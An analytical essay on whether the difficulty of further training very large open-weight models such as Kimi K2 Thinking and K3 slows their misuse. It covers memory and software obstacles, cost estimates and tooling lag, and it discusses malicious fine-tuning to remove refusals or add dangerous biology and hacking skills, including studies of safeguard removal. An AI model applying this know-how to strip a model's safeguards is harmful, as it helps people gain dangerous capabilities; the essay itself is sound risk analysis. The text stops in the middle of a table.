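# How far the difficulty of training very large open models limits their misuse

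## What is engineering friction, and how could it slow misuse?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Harmful changes include training the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests or gains dangerous skills that it lacked at release. This is hard with the largest open-weight models because they need data-centre hardware and the software for training them often fails at that size. Engineering friction is the labour, skill, hardware and failed attempts that a job takes beyond its computing cost. It may keep some people from misusing the largest models for as long as it lasts, although no developer designed it as a safety measure.

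In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that engineering friction deserves to be taken seriously. They hold that open weights generally help malicious actors, but that the largest models take so much computing and expertise to run and fine-tune that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They also warn that a single altered copy can reach a large number of users. This spread could offset the protection that friction provides, so how far friction limits misuse depends largely on which effect is stronger.

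### Weights, training and refusals

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* likens them to billions or trillions of dials. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on private servers and lets customers send in questions, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stresses that nobody can recall such a release once people have copies.

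Developers first pre-train a model by running enormous amounts of text through it, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. All later training is called post-training, which Bengio and colleagues describe as moderately demanding in computing and highly demanding in labour. A person who downloads a finished model therefore gets the most expensive stage free, and any further training they do is post-training, where labour matters most. One form of this is fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on chosen data or tasks. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) gives its typical cost as less than 1 percent of the original training cost. But leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so 1 percent of that can still be millions.

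Refusal training is the part of post-training in which developers teach a model to decline harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Companies that host their own models also filter out dangerous questions and answers, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running a downloaded copy can easily switch such filters off. The model's tendency to refuse remains, because it is in the weights. Engineering friction matters because removing that tendency permanently means changing the weights.

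There are two main ways to change an open model by training. Full-parameter training updates every weight, so the hardware has to hold the whole model plus several extra numbers per weight, which are used to calculate the updates. Adapter training, usually done with a technique called LoRA, leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of added weights, which takes much less memory. *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, a product notice from Fireworks AI, offers full-parameter training of an earlier Kimi model to customers who already use LoRA and want better quality.

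Kimi K3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, whose weights form many sub-networks, called experts, with only a few used for each piece of text. According to the newsletter Latent Space, 16 of its 896 experts are active at a time, using 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, or under 4 percent. This keeps the computation for each word low. But the next word may need different experts, so the machines must keep all of them readily available.

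### Two aims of malicious fine-tuning

Malicious fine-tuning can aim to end a model's refusals, which gives access to knowledge it already has, or to teach it harmful skills. Wallace and colleagues tried both on a near-final version of gpt-oss. They cut refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly zero and found that the model could keep its scores on general tests. Adding skills in biology and hacking took specialist data, and they thought a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of it. They assumed an attacker who had technical knowledge, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure computing budget, but who could not have built a model of that level from scratch.

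Wallace and colleagues worked with the training stack that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. A training stack is the layers of software needed to train a model on a given set of chips. Because theirs already worked, the experiment measured what malicious fine-tuning can achieve once the engineering is done. That is the right thing to measure for a worst case, but an outsider would first have to get a training stack working.

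### What an attacker pays for

The attacker's total cost has five parts. The first is renting chips for the training run that succeeds. The second is skilled labour, because someone has to get the training stack working, notice when a run has gone wrong and judge whether the result is any good. The third is failed attempts, which use chip time and labour but produce nothing usable. The fourth is training data, which may cost little if the aim is to stop the model refusing requests, but a lot if the aim is to teach it a rare skill. The fifth is running the finished model, known as serving, which for a very large model occupies data-centre chips for as long as anyone uses it.

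An invented example shows how little the computing can cost. Suppose someone wants to train a trillion-parameter model to stop refusing requests. They rent sixteen chips for $40 an hour in total, and a training run lasts ten hours, so the successful run costs $400. The software is poor, so only one run in ten works, and the faults appear only at the end. Each attempt also takes fifteen hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. The data cost $1,000, and the attacker then uses the model for sixty hours on the same chips.

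| Part of the cost | Poor software | Software that works first time | Someone else's finished copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for the successful run | $400 | $400 | $0 |
| Computing for failed attempts | $3,600 | $0 | $0 |
| Skilled labour, all attempts | $15,000 | $1,500 | $0 |
| Training data | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Serving | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Total | $22,400 | $5,300 | $2,400 |

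With poor software, the successful run accounts for less than 2 percent of the total cost. If each attempt costs *c* in computing, takes *h* hours of labour at an hourly wage *w*, and succeeds with probability *p*, then the expected cost of reaching a success is (*c* + *wh*) / *p*, plus the cost of data and serving. This formula is crude because it treats attempts as independent, although engineers learn from their failures. Much of the friction comes from a high *h* and a low *p*. Better software lowers *h* and raises *p*, which in the example cuts the total by about three quarters with no change in the price of chips. In the last column, somebody else has done the training and shared the result.

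Dollar figures also don't show who the friction stops. A skilled hobbyist may count their own time as free. An attacker without the skill has to find someone who has it, then either explain the purpose or conceal it. Either choice carries a risk that an hourly wage doesn't include. A cost of $22,400 would not deter a well-funded criminal group, let alone a state.

### An obstacle nobody planned

Some researchers try to build obstacles like this on purpose, through safeguards that survive further training, a property called tamper resistance. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, said that current techniques withstand at most a couple of hundred hostile training steps. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so designers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Friction can also make it more onerous.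 Tamper resistance increases the number of training steps needed, and friction affects how much time and effort each step takes, so faster training software weakens both.

Engineering friction makes training harder for everyone, whereas a designed safeguard is meant to make only harmful training hard. A hospital adapting a model to its own records struggles with the same broken software as an attacker, and so does a university group studying how refusals work. Most people who want that software fixed have legitimate reasons, and those who fix it tend to publish the result.

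Workshop Labs, a company that built a training stack for Moonshot's large model Kimi K2 Thinking, ran into this friction in March 2026. In a Hacker News discussion that the user addiefoote8 started, one participant from the project called the existing open-source software for big models "surprisingly pretty abysmal". A colleague wrote that the company would hold back its own code for a week or two to check whether publishing it would spread dangerous biological capabilities. The code was about fifty times as fast as other open code on comparatively small sets of chips. The staff expected to find no such risk, but their decision to check suggests that people who build training tools regard friction as a possible, if doubtful, safeguard.

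Engineering friction is currently greatest for the largest open-weight models, which also tend to be the most capable, so it is greatest roughly where it would do the most good. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, laboratory director Rambhatla warns that the consequences of removing safety features grow as models become more powerful.

### The warning of 2023

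In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argued that ever easier fine-tuning is itself a hazard. They treated risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and addressed only hazard, which they defined as the severity and prevalence of sources of harm.

Chan and colleagues' main argument concerns small non-state groups that already want to carry out, say, a chemical attack. Fine-tuning doesn't change what such a group hopes to gain, but it may well make the attack easier, because a suitably trained model could coach the group through the parts it would otherwise get wrong. Cheaper fine-tuning therefore raises the net benefit that all these groups expect from an attack, and some that stood to lose by trying now stand to gain. Chan and colleagues conclude that, on balance, more groups would act,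 though not necessarily all of them.

Cheaper fine-tuning helps defenders too, but Chan and colleagues argued that this would not offset the advantage to attackers. They had in mind defence by states, which deter attacks by identifying and punishing culprits. States can already pay for whatever models they need. They mostly lack sensors in the right places, and fine-tuning neither supplies those nor settles who may arrest whom across a border. This reasoning is persuasive for chemical attacks but much less so for computer security, where defenders can use the same models to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. Chan and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more in that field.

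They also answered the objection that better algorithms will soon let anyone train a capable model from scratch, without needing to download one. If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and that cost halved every nine months, it would take about twelve years to fall to $1,000. Societies could use that time to prepare, but open-weight models shorten it.

Another concern is that people might share the cost of training by pooling scattered computers or merging models they had trained separately. Capable models would then multiply faster than anyone could test them.

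Chan and colleagues wrote little about the engineering itself. In an appendix, they named gathering data and writing code as the two main barriers of expertise, but judged the code barrier "relatively insignificant" because tutorials and free software were plentiful. They thought removing safeguards was extremely cheap, but were unsure how easily an attacker could find data to teach a model new dangerous skills.

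The expectation about safeguards has held up best. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported over 6,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had altered with one popular method of removing safeguards, up from about 600 in 2024. Schwartz, an interviewee, said this once took a senior data scientist and now takes only internet access and a $400 laptop. Data are also easier to get, at least for ordinary purposes. Bengio and colleagues report that artificially generated data are reducing the labour in post-training, and that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones. They also find that many projects depend less on large central data centres than before, which supports part of the worry about pooled computing.

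The judgement about code has held up less well. One of the two studies that Chan and colleagues cited for cheap safeguard removal used a model with 13 billion parameters, less than a two-hundredth of the size of Kimi K3. The $400 laptop also has far too little memory for a 1.56-terabyte model. Tutorials and free software did make the coding a minor matter for models of modest size. For the largest ones, Workshop Labs still had to build its own training stack more than two years later, and in November 2026 Tse and colleagues still counted technical expertise among the barriers.

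## Why is a trillion-parameter model hard to train further?

Anyone can use the number of weights in a very large model to calculate how much memory further training will take, but failures in the training software only appear when somebody tries to train it.

### The memory for full-parameter training

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) breaks down how training uses memory. In each training step, the model makes predictions about some text, and the software measures the errors and traces them back to calculate a gradient for each weight, a number that shows how the weight should change. Adam, one of the most popular training procedures, also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set how far the weight moves.

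The working copy of a weight takes 2 bytes, and so does its gradient. Rounding at that precision would erase small changes, so the software also keeps a 4-byte copy of each weight, and it uses 4 bytes for each of the two averages. The total is 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes for a trillion weights. The table repeats the calculation for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*.

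| What training stores | Bytes per weight | One trillion weights | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights | 2 | 2 TB | 5.6 TB |
| Gradients | 2 | 2 TB | 5.6 TB |
| Precise copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB | 11.2 TB |
| Average of recent gradients | 4 | 4 TB | 11.2 TB |
| Average of their squares | 4 | 4 TB | 11.2 TB |
| Total | 16 | 16 TB | 44.8 TB |
| H200 chips needed to hold it | | 114 | 318 |

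The last row assumes Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip with 141 GB of memory. At eight chips per machine, full-parameter training takes 15 machines for a trillion weights and 40 for Kimi K3. Training K3 this way takes almost 29 times as much memory as its 1.56 TB download. Small models have this gap too. Rajbhandari and colleagues described a model with 1.5 billion weights that took up just 3 GB, but the standard software of 2019 could not train it on a 32 GB chip.

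Real training runs need more chips than the table gives, because they also need working memory. The software has to keep many intermediate results from the prediction stage until it has traced the errors back through them. For a model with 100 billion weights, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that these results take up around 60 GB for a batch of 32 texts, even after a standard technique for shrinking them. They also saw runs stop for lack of memory while over 30 percent of it was free, because the free space was in scattered pieces too small to use. If 30 percent of the memory on every H200 were unusable for this reason, a model with a trillion weights would need 163 chips instead of 114.

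One poorly written function can also suddenly increase the working memory needed. Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* how their company, Applied Compute, prepared to offer full-parameter training of K3. One simple mathematical function inside the experts would have used over 100 GB of each chip's roughly 270 GB if they had written it in the obvious way.

Engineers can use fewer chips by keeping some of the training data in a machine's main memory, which is slower but cheaper. Feng and Bertoncini kept the 2-byte working copy of the weights on the chips and put the precise copy, the averages and a store of gradients in main memory. They also stored the averages at lower precision. Even so, main memory had to hold 12 bytes per weight, or 33.6 TB for K3, before they cut that by nearly a third. Moonshot's technical report on an earlier model, *Kimi K2* (2025),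 describes a similar arrangement. The weights and gradients alone took about 6 TB, spread over 256 chips, and when the team had few machines, it could move some of the other data to main memory, of which each machine had 2 TB. So 114 chips isn't the minimum for a trillion weights, but full-parameter training at this size still takes a cluster of expensive machines.

Training a model this large also takes a lot of storage. Teams regularly save the whole state of a training run so that they don't have to start over after a crash. For K3, one save is about 28 TB, or 10 bytes per weight. Feng and Bertoncini calculated that writing it to the shared file systems they had used would take 75 to 90 minutes. A team with ordinary storage would have to either spend hours saving or risk losing hours of work.

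### Why adapter training fits on one machine

Only the weights that training changes need 16 bytes each. Adapter training keeps the original weights fixed, so they need only the 2-byte working copy, without the precise copy, averages or stored gradients. Compression can shrink the working copy further.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of its trillion-parameter model, already compressed in November 2025. According to *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, the company reduced the expert weights to 4 bits (half a byte) each during post-training to make the model faster and cheaper to run. Willison gave the download size as 594 GB, compared with 1.03 TB for the original K2.

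In theory, training an adapter reduces the requirement from at least 15 machines to one. A machine with eight H200 chips has 1,128 GB of memory, of which 534 GB remains after loading K2 Thinking. An adapter with 10 billion weights, 1 percent as many as the model, would take 160 GB at 16 bytes per weight. That would leave 374 GB for working memory.

vLLM's *Kimi K2 Think*, a guide to running the model with a popular open program, recommends the same eight chips just for using it. Anyone with the hardware to run K2 Thinking at full size therefore has roughly the hardware to train it with an adapter. The memory requirement does keep out hobbyists, but they couldn't have run the model on their own machines anyway. For people who do have such a machine, any remaining difficulty has to come from the software.

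Kimi K3 is too big for one of these machines even in compressed form. Two of them hold 2,256 GB, which leaves about 700 GB after loading the model. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a working two-machine setup for running the model. The first published training run used far more hardware. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how developers of open software for running and training models trained an adapter on 64 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, each with about twice the memory of an H200. After twelve hours of training, K3 solved 23 of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, up from 13.

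LMSYS needed the extra hardware partly because it used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training then favours whatever worked. This requires one copy of the model to produce the attempts and another for training. LMSYS compressed the first copy but kept the second in 16-bit form. At their largest, the two copies would not fit on the chips together, so LMSYS had to alternate between them. Training a model to imitate written examples needs no second copy. The calculation that one or two machines are enough applies to this simpler kind of training, and only if the software can work with compressed weights.

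### What mixture-of-experts models add

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router decides which experts handle each token (a word or a fragment of one). According to Moonshot AI, K3 has 93 layers, and all but one have 896 experts each, so the model has more than 82,000 in total.

Nearly all the weights are in these experts. Feng and Bertoncini report that the experts the router selects have about 49 billion of the 104 billion active weights. The router selects 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, or one in 56, so all 896 experts across the layers must have about 2.74 trillion weights, or 98 percent of the model. Training that skips the experts therefore leaves nearly all the weights unchanged, although the remaining 2 percent are used for every token.

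Developers have a good reason to build models this way. The K2 team found that adding experts improved a model without increasing the computation per token, though *Kimi K2* notes that it also brought "increased infrastructure complexity". The team stopped at 384 experts per layer, and K3 has more than twice as many. Using many experts keeps the computation needed to run a model low for its size but makes the model awkward to train, so the engineering has become harder as developers have made models more efficient.

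Uneven load makes training harder. A router may send many tokens to some experts and none to others. A chip that holds popular experts can then run out of memory while others sit idle, and the K2 team had to guard against such crashes early in training. *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP*, from the AI company Nous Research, describes an extreme case. Eight chips were meant to share the work, but the router's starting weights were all zero, so it sent every token to one chip. A week later the Nous team found that a standard software routine gave wrong gradients for any expert that had received no tokens.

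Placing experts on different chips also means moving data between them. In every layer with experts, each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back, and the exchange is repeated when the software traces errors back through the model. When Nous Research spread the experts over four chips instead of two, training slowed from 6,599 to 4,624 tokens a second, and one communication routine's share of the chips' time rose from 19 to 38 percent. The company behind the coding tool Cursor rewrote this kind of code for its own training, which made the whole system 1.41 times as fast, according to Cursor's *mixture of kittens*.

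Data moves more slowly between machines than within one. In 2019, Rajbhandari and colleagues split a conventional model with 40 billion weights across two machines using the methods of the day, and the chips ran at less than 5 percent of their top speed. Connections have improved a great deal since then, but the difference is still a reason to prefer training that fits on one machine. Latent Space reported that Moonshot released its own library for moving data between experts together with K3, which makes the problem easier for outsiders.

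Compressed weights save memory but are hard to train. Training makes very small changes to the weights, but a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, so a change much smaller than the gap between two values is lost to rounding. An adapter avoids changing the compressed weights, but the software still has to trace errors back through them. Standard libraries could not train the compressed experts in K2 Thinking. Expanding the whole model to 16 bits avoids the compression problem, but the model then takes up about 2 TB and no longer fits on an eight-chip machine. An outsider who wants to train the experts cheaply therefore needs software written for that compressed format.

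Some published code, including the routing code released with K2 Thinking, was also written only to run the model, not to train it. Feng and Bertoncini ran into a related problem with K3. To save time, the serving software multiplies certain weights together once, when it loads the model, and stores the results. Reinforcement learning constantly changes the weights, so the stored results went out of date and quietly corrupted the text that the model was producing for its own training.

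New designs bring new faults of this kind. K2.5, the predecessor that LMSYS uses for comparison, closely resembled models that LMSYS's software already ran well. K3 did not, because Moonshot had changed how the model keeps track of earlier text, how information passes between layers and how the experts work internally. None of the existing low-level code for experts worked on K3 without changes. Cursor's faster code was also written for an older design, which Kimi models used only up to K2.7.

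### Teaching Kimi K2 Thinking to talk like Yoda

In March 2026, Workshop Labs published an account of what happens when a capable outsider tries to train one of these models with existing open software. One of its engineers tried to train Kimi K2 Thinking to talk like Yoda, the Star Wars character who puts his words in an unusual order. This was a good test because the task is harmless and anyone can tell from a few replies whether the training has worked.

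The engineer ran into one software fault after another, even though the weights were public, the compressed model fitted on one eight-chip machine, and changing a model's speaking style is one of the most modest aims fine-tuning can have. The libraries could not train the compressed experts, and the routing code was not meant for training.

The engineer got the model to talk like Yoda, but only by training parts of the model other than the experts. The training ran at 364 tokens a second and cost 6 to 9 times as much as the same work from a hosted training service, which trains a model on the customer's data and runs the hardware itself.

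These limits matter more for larger training jobs. At 364 tokens a second, training on a thousand examples of a thousand tokens each takes about 46 minutes, and training on a hundred million tokens takes a little over three days. Someone who wants to change a model's manner with a small set of examples can tolerate slow software and nine times the cost, because the total is still small. Speed and price would be greater obstacles for someone teaching the model a difficult subject from a large body of text. They might also need to train the experts, which the Yoda test could not do.

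Workshop Labs gave up on Hugging Face's libraries because, as addiefoote8 wrote in the Hacker News discussion, the team had found them too messy for this model. Its own training stack later reached 6,660 tokens a second on one machine. But the team had already used the libraries to produce a visible change in a trillion-parameter model. The libraries' faults mostly limited how much training the engineer could do and made it more expensive, but did not prevent it.

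The Yoda test was a single attempt by a specialist, so it is weak evidence of how often others would succeed. It also did not test whether refusals can be removed without training the experts. This is plausible because refusing, like a speaking style, is more a matter of behaviour than knowledge.

### Is this just ordinary engineering?

Some readers of the account objected that it described ordinary research engineering. They argued that research software is often broken and that people who train models for a living expect to spend their time repairing it. If they are right, training K2 Thinking is a normal job, and the account is not evidence that anything special protects the model.

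The log that Nous Research kept supports this account of the work. Its engineers already had a heavily modified training stack, and their test model had only 30 billion parameters, about a thirty-fifth as many as K2. They still spent from 14 November to 9 December tracking down faults. They concluded that "the bottlenecks are never where you expect them" and described this process as normal when building at scale, though it rarely appears in polished papers.

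But engineering friction consists of ordinary work, which can be routine for specialists and still out of reach for everyone else. At the $100 an hour assumed in the earlier hypothetical example, four weeks of one engineer's time would cost $16,000. An attacker would probably need less, since Nous Research spent much of the month making its training faster, and an attacker could accept a slow run. The few faults that made its training wrong, rather than slow, are a better guide to the work an attacker would need to do.

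Experience matters most with those faults, because they often produce no error message. Nous Research noticed a small but steady difference in its training results and traced it to two programs that rounded numbers differently. LMSYS built its checks on K3 before it worked on the training itself. One of them tests whether the model producing the text is using the newly trained adapter, because the file can transfer successfully without being used. A beginner might not think to check this and could spend days on a run that had changed nothing.

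How much a silent fault protects against misuse depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to remove a model's refusals can ask it a few forbidden questions and see at once whether the training worked. A fault could go unnoticed for much longer when the attacker is trying to teach the model a dangerous skill, because they may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. The readers' objection is therefore stronger for removing safeguards than for teaching new skills.

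The difficulty of training these models should not be relied on to limit misuse for long, because companies pay for the ordinary engineering that reduces it and often share the results. Nous Research, for example, published all its improvements. LMSYS worked with Moonshot and Nvidia before K3's release and had adapter training ready on the day the weights came out.

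## How fast has the training software caught up?

Tooling lag is the time between a model's release and the first working way for outsiders to train it. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and about five weeks later a hosted training service let anyone who signed up train it. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 with almost three times as many weights, and outsiders could train it on the day the weights came out. Open training software had improved a great deal by then, but Moonshot had also let other developers prepare before the release.

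### Fitting models onto fewer chips

In 2019, developers training a model on several chips usually gave each chip different text and a full copy of everything that training stores, which takes 16 bytes per weight. Extra chips made training faster but did not make room for a larger model. ZeRO, which Rajbhandari and colleagues developed at Microsoft, divides the stored data among the chips, and each chip fetches what it lacks when it needs it. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the data takes up 24 GB on every chip under the older method, but 3 GB per chip when ZeRO divides all of it among eight. The team trained models with over 100 billion weights on 400 chips, and in 2020 Microsoft began releasing the code in a free library called DeepSpeed. Researchers with a large cluster no longer had to work out for themselves how to fit a model onto it, but most people did not have such a cluster.

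Adapter training, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, reduced the number of chips needed for fine-tuning. Microsoft researchers introduced one such method, LoRA, in 2021 and tested it on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The frozen model alone takes up 350 GB at 2 bytes per weight, so any large further saving had to come from shrinking it.

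QLoRA, which researchers at the University of Washington published in 2023, does this by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits each and expanding them to 16 bits in small groups as the calculation needs them. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on a single 48 GB chip, while full-parameter training would have needed over 780 GB of memory. A university department or a small company could afford such a chip. The same idea allows one eight-chip machine to hold K2 Thinking and an adapter.

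Packaged libraries such as TRL and Axolotl then let people who could not have written the code use these techniques. A user only has to choose a model, a dataset and a method. Snowflake's *ArcticTraining* (2025) points out that many of these libraries depend heavily on one component, the Hugging Face Trainer. Sharing a component saves work, but if it handles a model badly, switching to another package that uses it is unlikely to help. Workshop Labs was in this position with K2 Thinking.

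### Software for mixture-of-experts models

Most of these tools were built when large open models used all their weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models need to be split across chips differently, because the experts run best under one kind of split and the parts that every token uses run best under another. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a free library that can split the two separately. Companies and universities have used it on models with up to trillions of weights and on clusters of thousands of chips.

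Nvidia tested the library on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with about 671 billion weights, using either 1,024 of its older H100 chips or 256 of its newer GB200s. Each GB200 did almost three times as much useful computing as an H100, partly because of how the chips are connected. Nvidia spread the experts over groups of 64 chips, and a group of H100s that size takes up eight machines. With standard software, moving tokens between those machines would have taken nearly half of each training step, so the engineers had to write special code to speed up the transfers and hide the remaining delay. GB200s come in groups of 72 with fast connections throughout, which largely solved the problem without that extra engineering.

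PyTorch, the project behind the most widely used framework for training neural networks, ran a similar test with the cloud company Nebius. They trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 Nvidia B200 chips with an open library called TorchTitan. Adding a faster way to move tokens between experts and a more compact number format made training 41 percent faster. They published their scripts and settings, so anyone who rents the same cluster can repeat the run. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the cluster would cost $768 an hour.

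Both tests measured pre-training speed, which matters less to someone who only wants to fine-tune a model. Each step of Nvidia's run processed over 33 million tokens. A fine-tuning set of a thousand examples, each a thousand tokens long, would be about 3 percent of that.

For fine-tuning, Megatron Core matters more as a component of other software than on its own. Several open programs for reinforcement learning use it for the training itself, with a converter that reads models in Hugging Face's format. Miles, the program that LMSYS used for its adapter run on K3, is also built on it. K3 passes more information between layers than Megatron is designed to carry from one group of chips to the next. The Miles developers packed the extra data into the one item that Megatron carries and unpacked it on arrival, so they did not have to change Megatron. They still had to write other parts specifically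 for K3, but because Megatron is a good general library, they could start from a working system.

Fine-tuning takes far fewer chips than these pre-training tests. Fireworks AI's *How Fireworks scales frontier model training* describes the hardware the company uses for Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights. Full-parameter training takes 64 B200 chips, just over half the 114 H200s in the simple memory calculation, although each B200 has more memory. Adapter training takes one machine with eight B300s, with the frozen experts compressed.

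Training software for models of this size has also spread beyond Nvidia's chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports full-parameter training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Each chip has 64 GB of memory, less than half as much as an H200. An existing open recipe used only 11.67 percent of the chips' theoretical computing speed. The team raised this to 34.22 percent, which cuts training time by about two thirds.

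The institute's measurements show why the recipe had been slow. Communication between chips took up 52 percent of the chips' working time. About a quarter of the rest went on DeepSeek-V4's unusual method of looking back at earlier text, which had no efficient code for these chips.

The team then trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and allocating resources. The training included about 10,000 worked examples and raised the model's average score on four tests from 70.16 to 77.33 percent. Four months later, *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) added reinforcement learning, this time on the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The trained model solved 50.86 percent of 131 problems, up from 38.26 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 44.27 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol 45.04 percent. An institute with a dedicated platform team and a Huawei cluster can therefore improve a very large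 open model in a specialised field. The results are much weaker evidence of what an individual could do, though the next team can start from software that is almost three times as fast.

### How Workshop Labs made training fifty times as fast

Workshop Labs worked on a smaller scale, using one machine with eight H200 chips. After its engineers gave up on Hugging Face's libraries, they started with PrimeRL, an open program for reinforcement learning. addiefoote8 wrote that they added K2 Thinking to it and checked the result against Moonshot's hosted version. The comparison guarded against silent faults, because a correct copy should give nearly the same outputs as the original.

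Their first version trained at 125 tokens a second, a third of the speed that one of them had reached with Hugging Face's libraries in the Yoda test, although that test had left the model's experts untrained.

Part of the trouble came from FSDP, a method that works much like ZeRO. FSDP divides each layer's weights among the chips, then briefly reassembles the whole layer on every chip when the calculation reaches it. This works well for a conventional model, which uses the whole layer anyway. In K2 Thinking, a layer has 384 experts and each token uses eight of them, so moving experts around takes up much of the chips' time and memory. The engineers switched to expert parallelism, which keeps each expert on one chip and sends the tokens to it. After many further improvements, the same machine trained at 6,660 tokens a second.

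The table converts these speeds into prices at an assumed rent of $24 an hour for the machine, or $3 per chip.

| Software for K2 Thinking | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | Time for 100 million tokens | Cost for 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop Labs' first version | 125 | $53.33 | 9.3 days | $5,333 |
| Hugging Face libraries, experts untrained | 364 | $18.32 | 3.2 days | $1,832 |
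| Workshop Labs' improved version | 6,660 | $1.00 | 4.2 hours | $100 |

Rents vary between providers and over time. At $2 per chip, the final price would be $0.67 per million tokens, and at $5 it would be $1.67. At any rent, the improvement is 53-fold over Workshop Labs' own first version and about 18-fold over the libraries that were already available. The 18-fold figure is the fairer measure of how much easier the work made training for other people.

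For a small job, the time saved matters more than the money, because most of the work is finding out why a run failed. A run of a million tokens takes over two hours at 125 tokens a second, but two and a half minutes at 6,660. An engineer with the faster software can test many changes in one afternoon.

addiefoote8 also wrote that the code was cheaper per token than anything on the market, including Tinker, a hosted training service from the company Thinking Machines. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, put Tinker's price for training the later Kimi K2.6 at $4.40 per million tokens, rising to $4.84 in July 2026. Huynh wrote this for Beam, a rival cloud company, but the figures fit the claim. Workshop Labs' $1 covers only the machine, however, and leaves out the engineers who spent their time making the software work.

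Tinker can also be cheaper for small jobs. A machine costs $24 for an hour even if the training takes only a few minutes, and $24 buys almost five million tokens of training on Tinker at the July price. Someone with a smaller dataset would save money by using Tinker, but might still rent a machine to keep the work private.

Workshop Labs planned to publish its code, which would let anyone with a suitable machine train K2 Thinking at the higher speed without repeating the engineering.

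### Tinker, Fireworks and the tooling lag

Hosted training services do most of this work for their customers. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* describes one such service, Tinker, the first product of Thinking Machines. Customers write their training procedure as though they had a single chip, while Tinker divides the work among many chips and recovers when one crashes. At first it had a waiting list and offered only Qwen and Llama models.

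Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announced that the service had ended its waiting list and added K2 Thinking, the largest model on the service at that point. SiliconANGLE (2025) dates this to 12 December, 36 days after K2 Thinking's release. It also reports that customers could now send test questions to a model while it was still training, which makes it much easier to notice when a run has not changed the model.

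One outsider used Tinker to train K2 Thinking to write better jokes. A much smaller AI model graded the jokes, and training favoured the ones with high marks. The result, *jokegen2-1t-rl*, is a public adapter for a trillion-parameter model. Its maker had to design the marking scheme and collect examples, but did not have to rent a cluster or repair any training code. In the Yoda test, which had a similarly modest aim, the engineer had to do all the repairs to the training code.

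Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026. At the same time, it released a detailed technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure (MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentEnv), according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

Fireworks AI offered adapter training for K3 the same day, in a private preview for customers who asked for access. Its *Make Kimi K3 Yours* gives a price of about $65 for a small reinforcement-learning run of roughly 20 steps and 860,000 training tokens. The price includes the text the model generates for its own training, and a run takes 30 to 60 minutes. These figures come from the vendor and describe a job that suits its product.

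Fireworks demonstrated the service on two simple tasks. In the first, K3 had to combine a few numbers to reach a target, and within about ten steps it went from getting roughly 80 percent of the way there to solving almost every problem. In the second, it had to cross a grid without stepping into a hole, and it improved from succeeding about half the time to succeeding on almost every attempt. A computer can mark both tasks automatically, and K3 already had the arithmetic and reasoning they required. The demonstrations show that outsiders could train K3 cheaply, but they reveal little about how far such training could go.

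The table gives the earliest documented dates for three models with at least a trillion weights. These models are far larger than the biggest open-weight releases of earlier years, such as BLOOM (2022, 176 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (2024, 405 billion). One cell is blank because there is no firm date for it.

| Model | Released | Public fine-tune by outsiders | Hosted training | Usable open software |
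|---|---|---|---|---|
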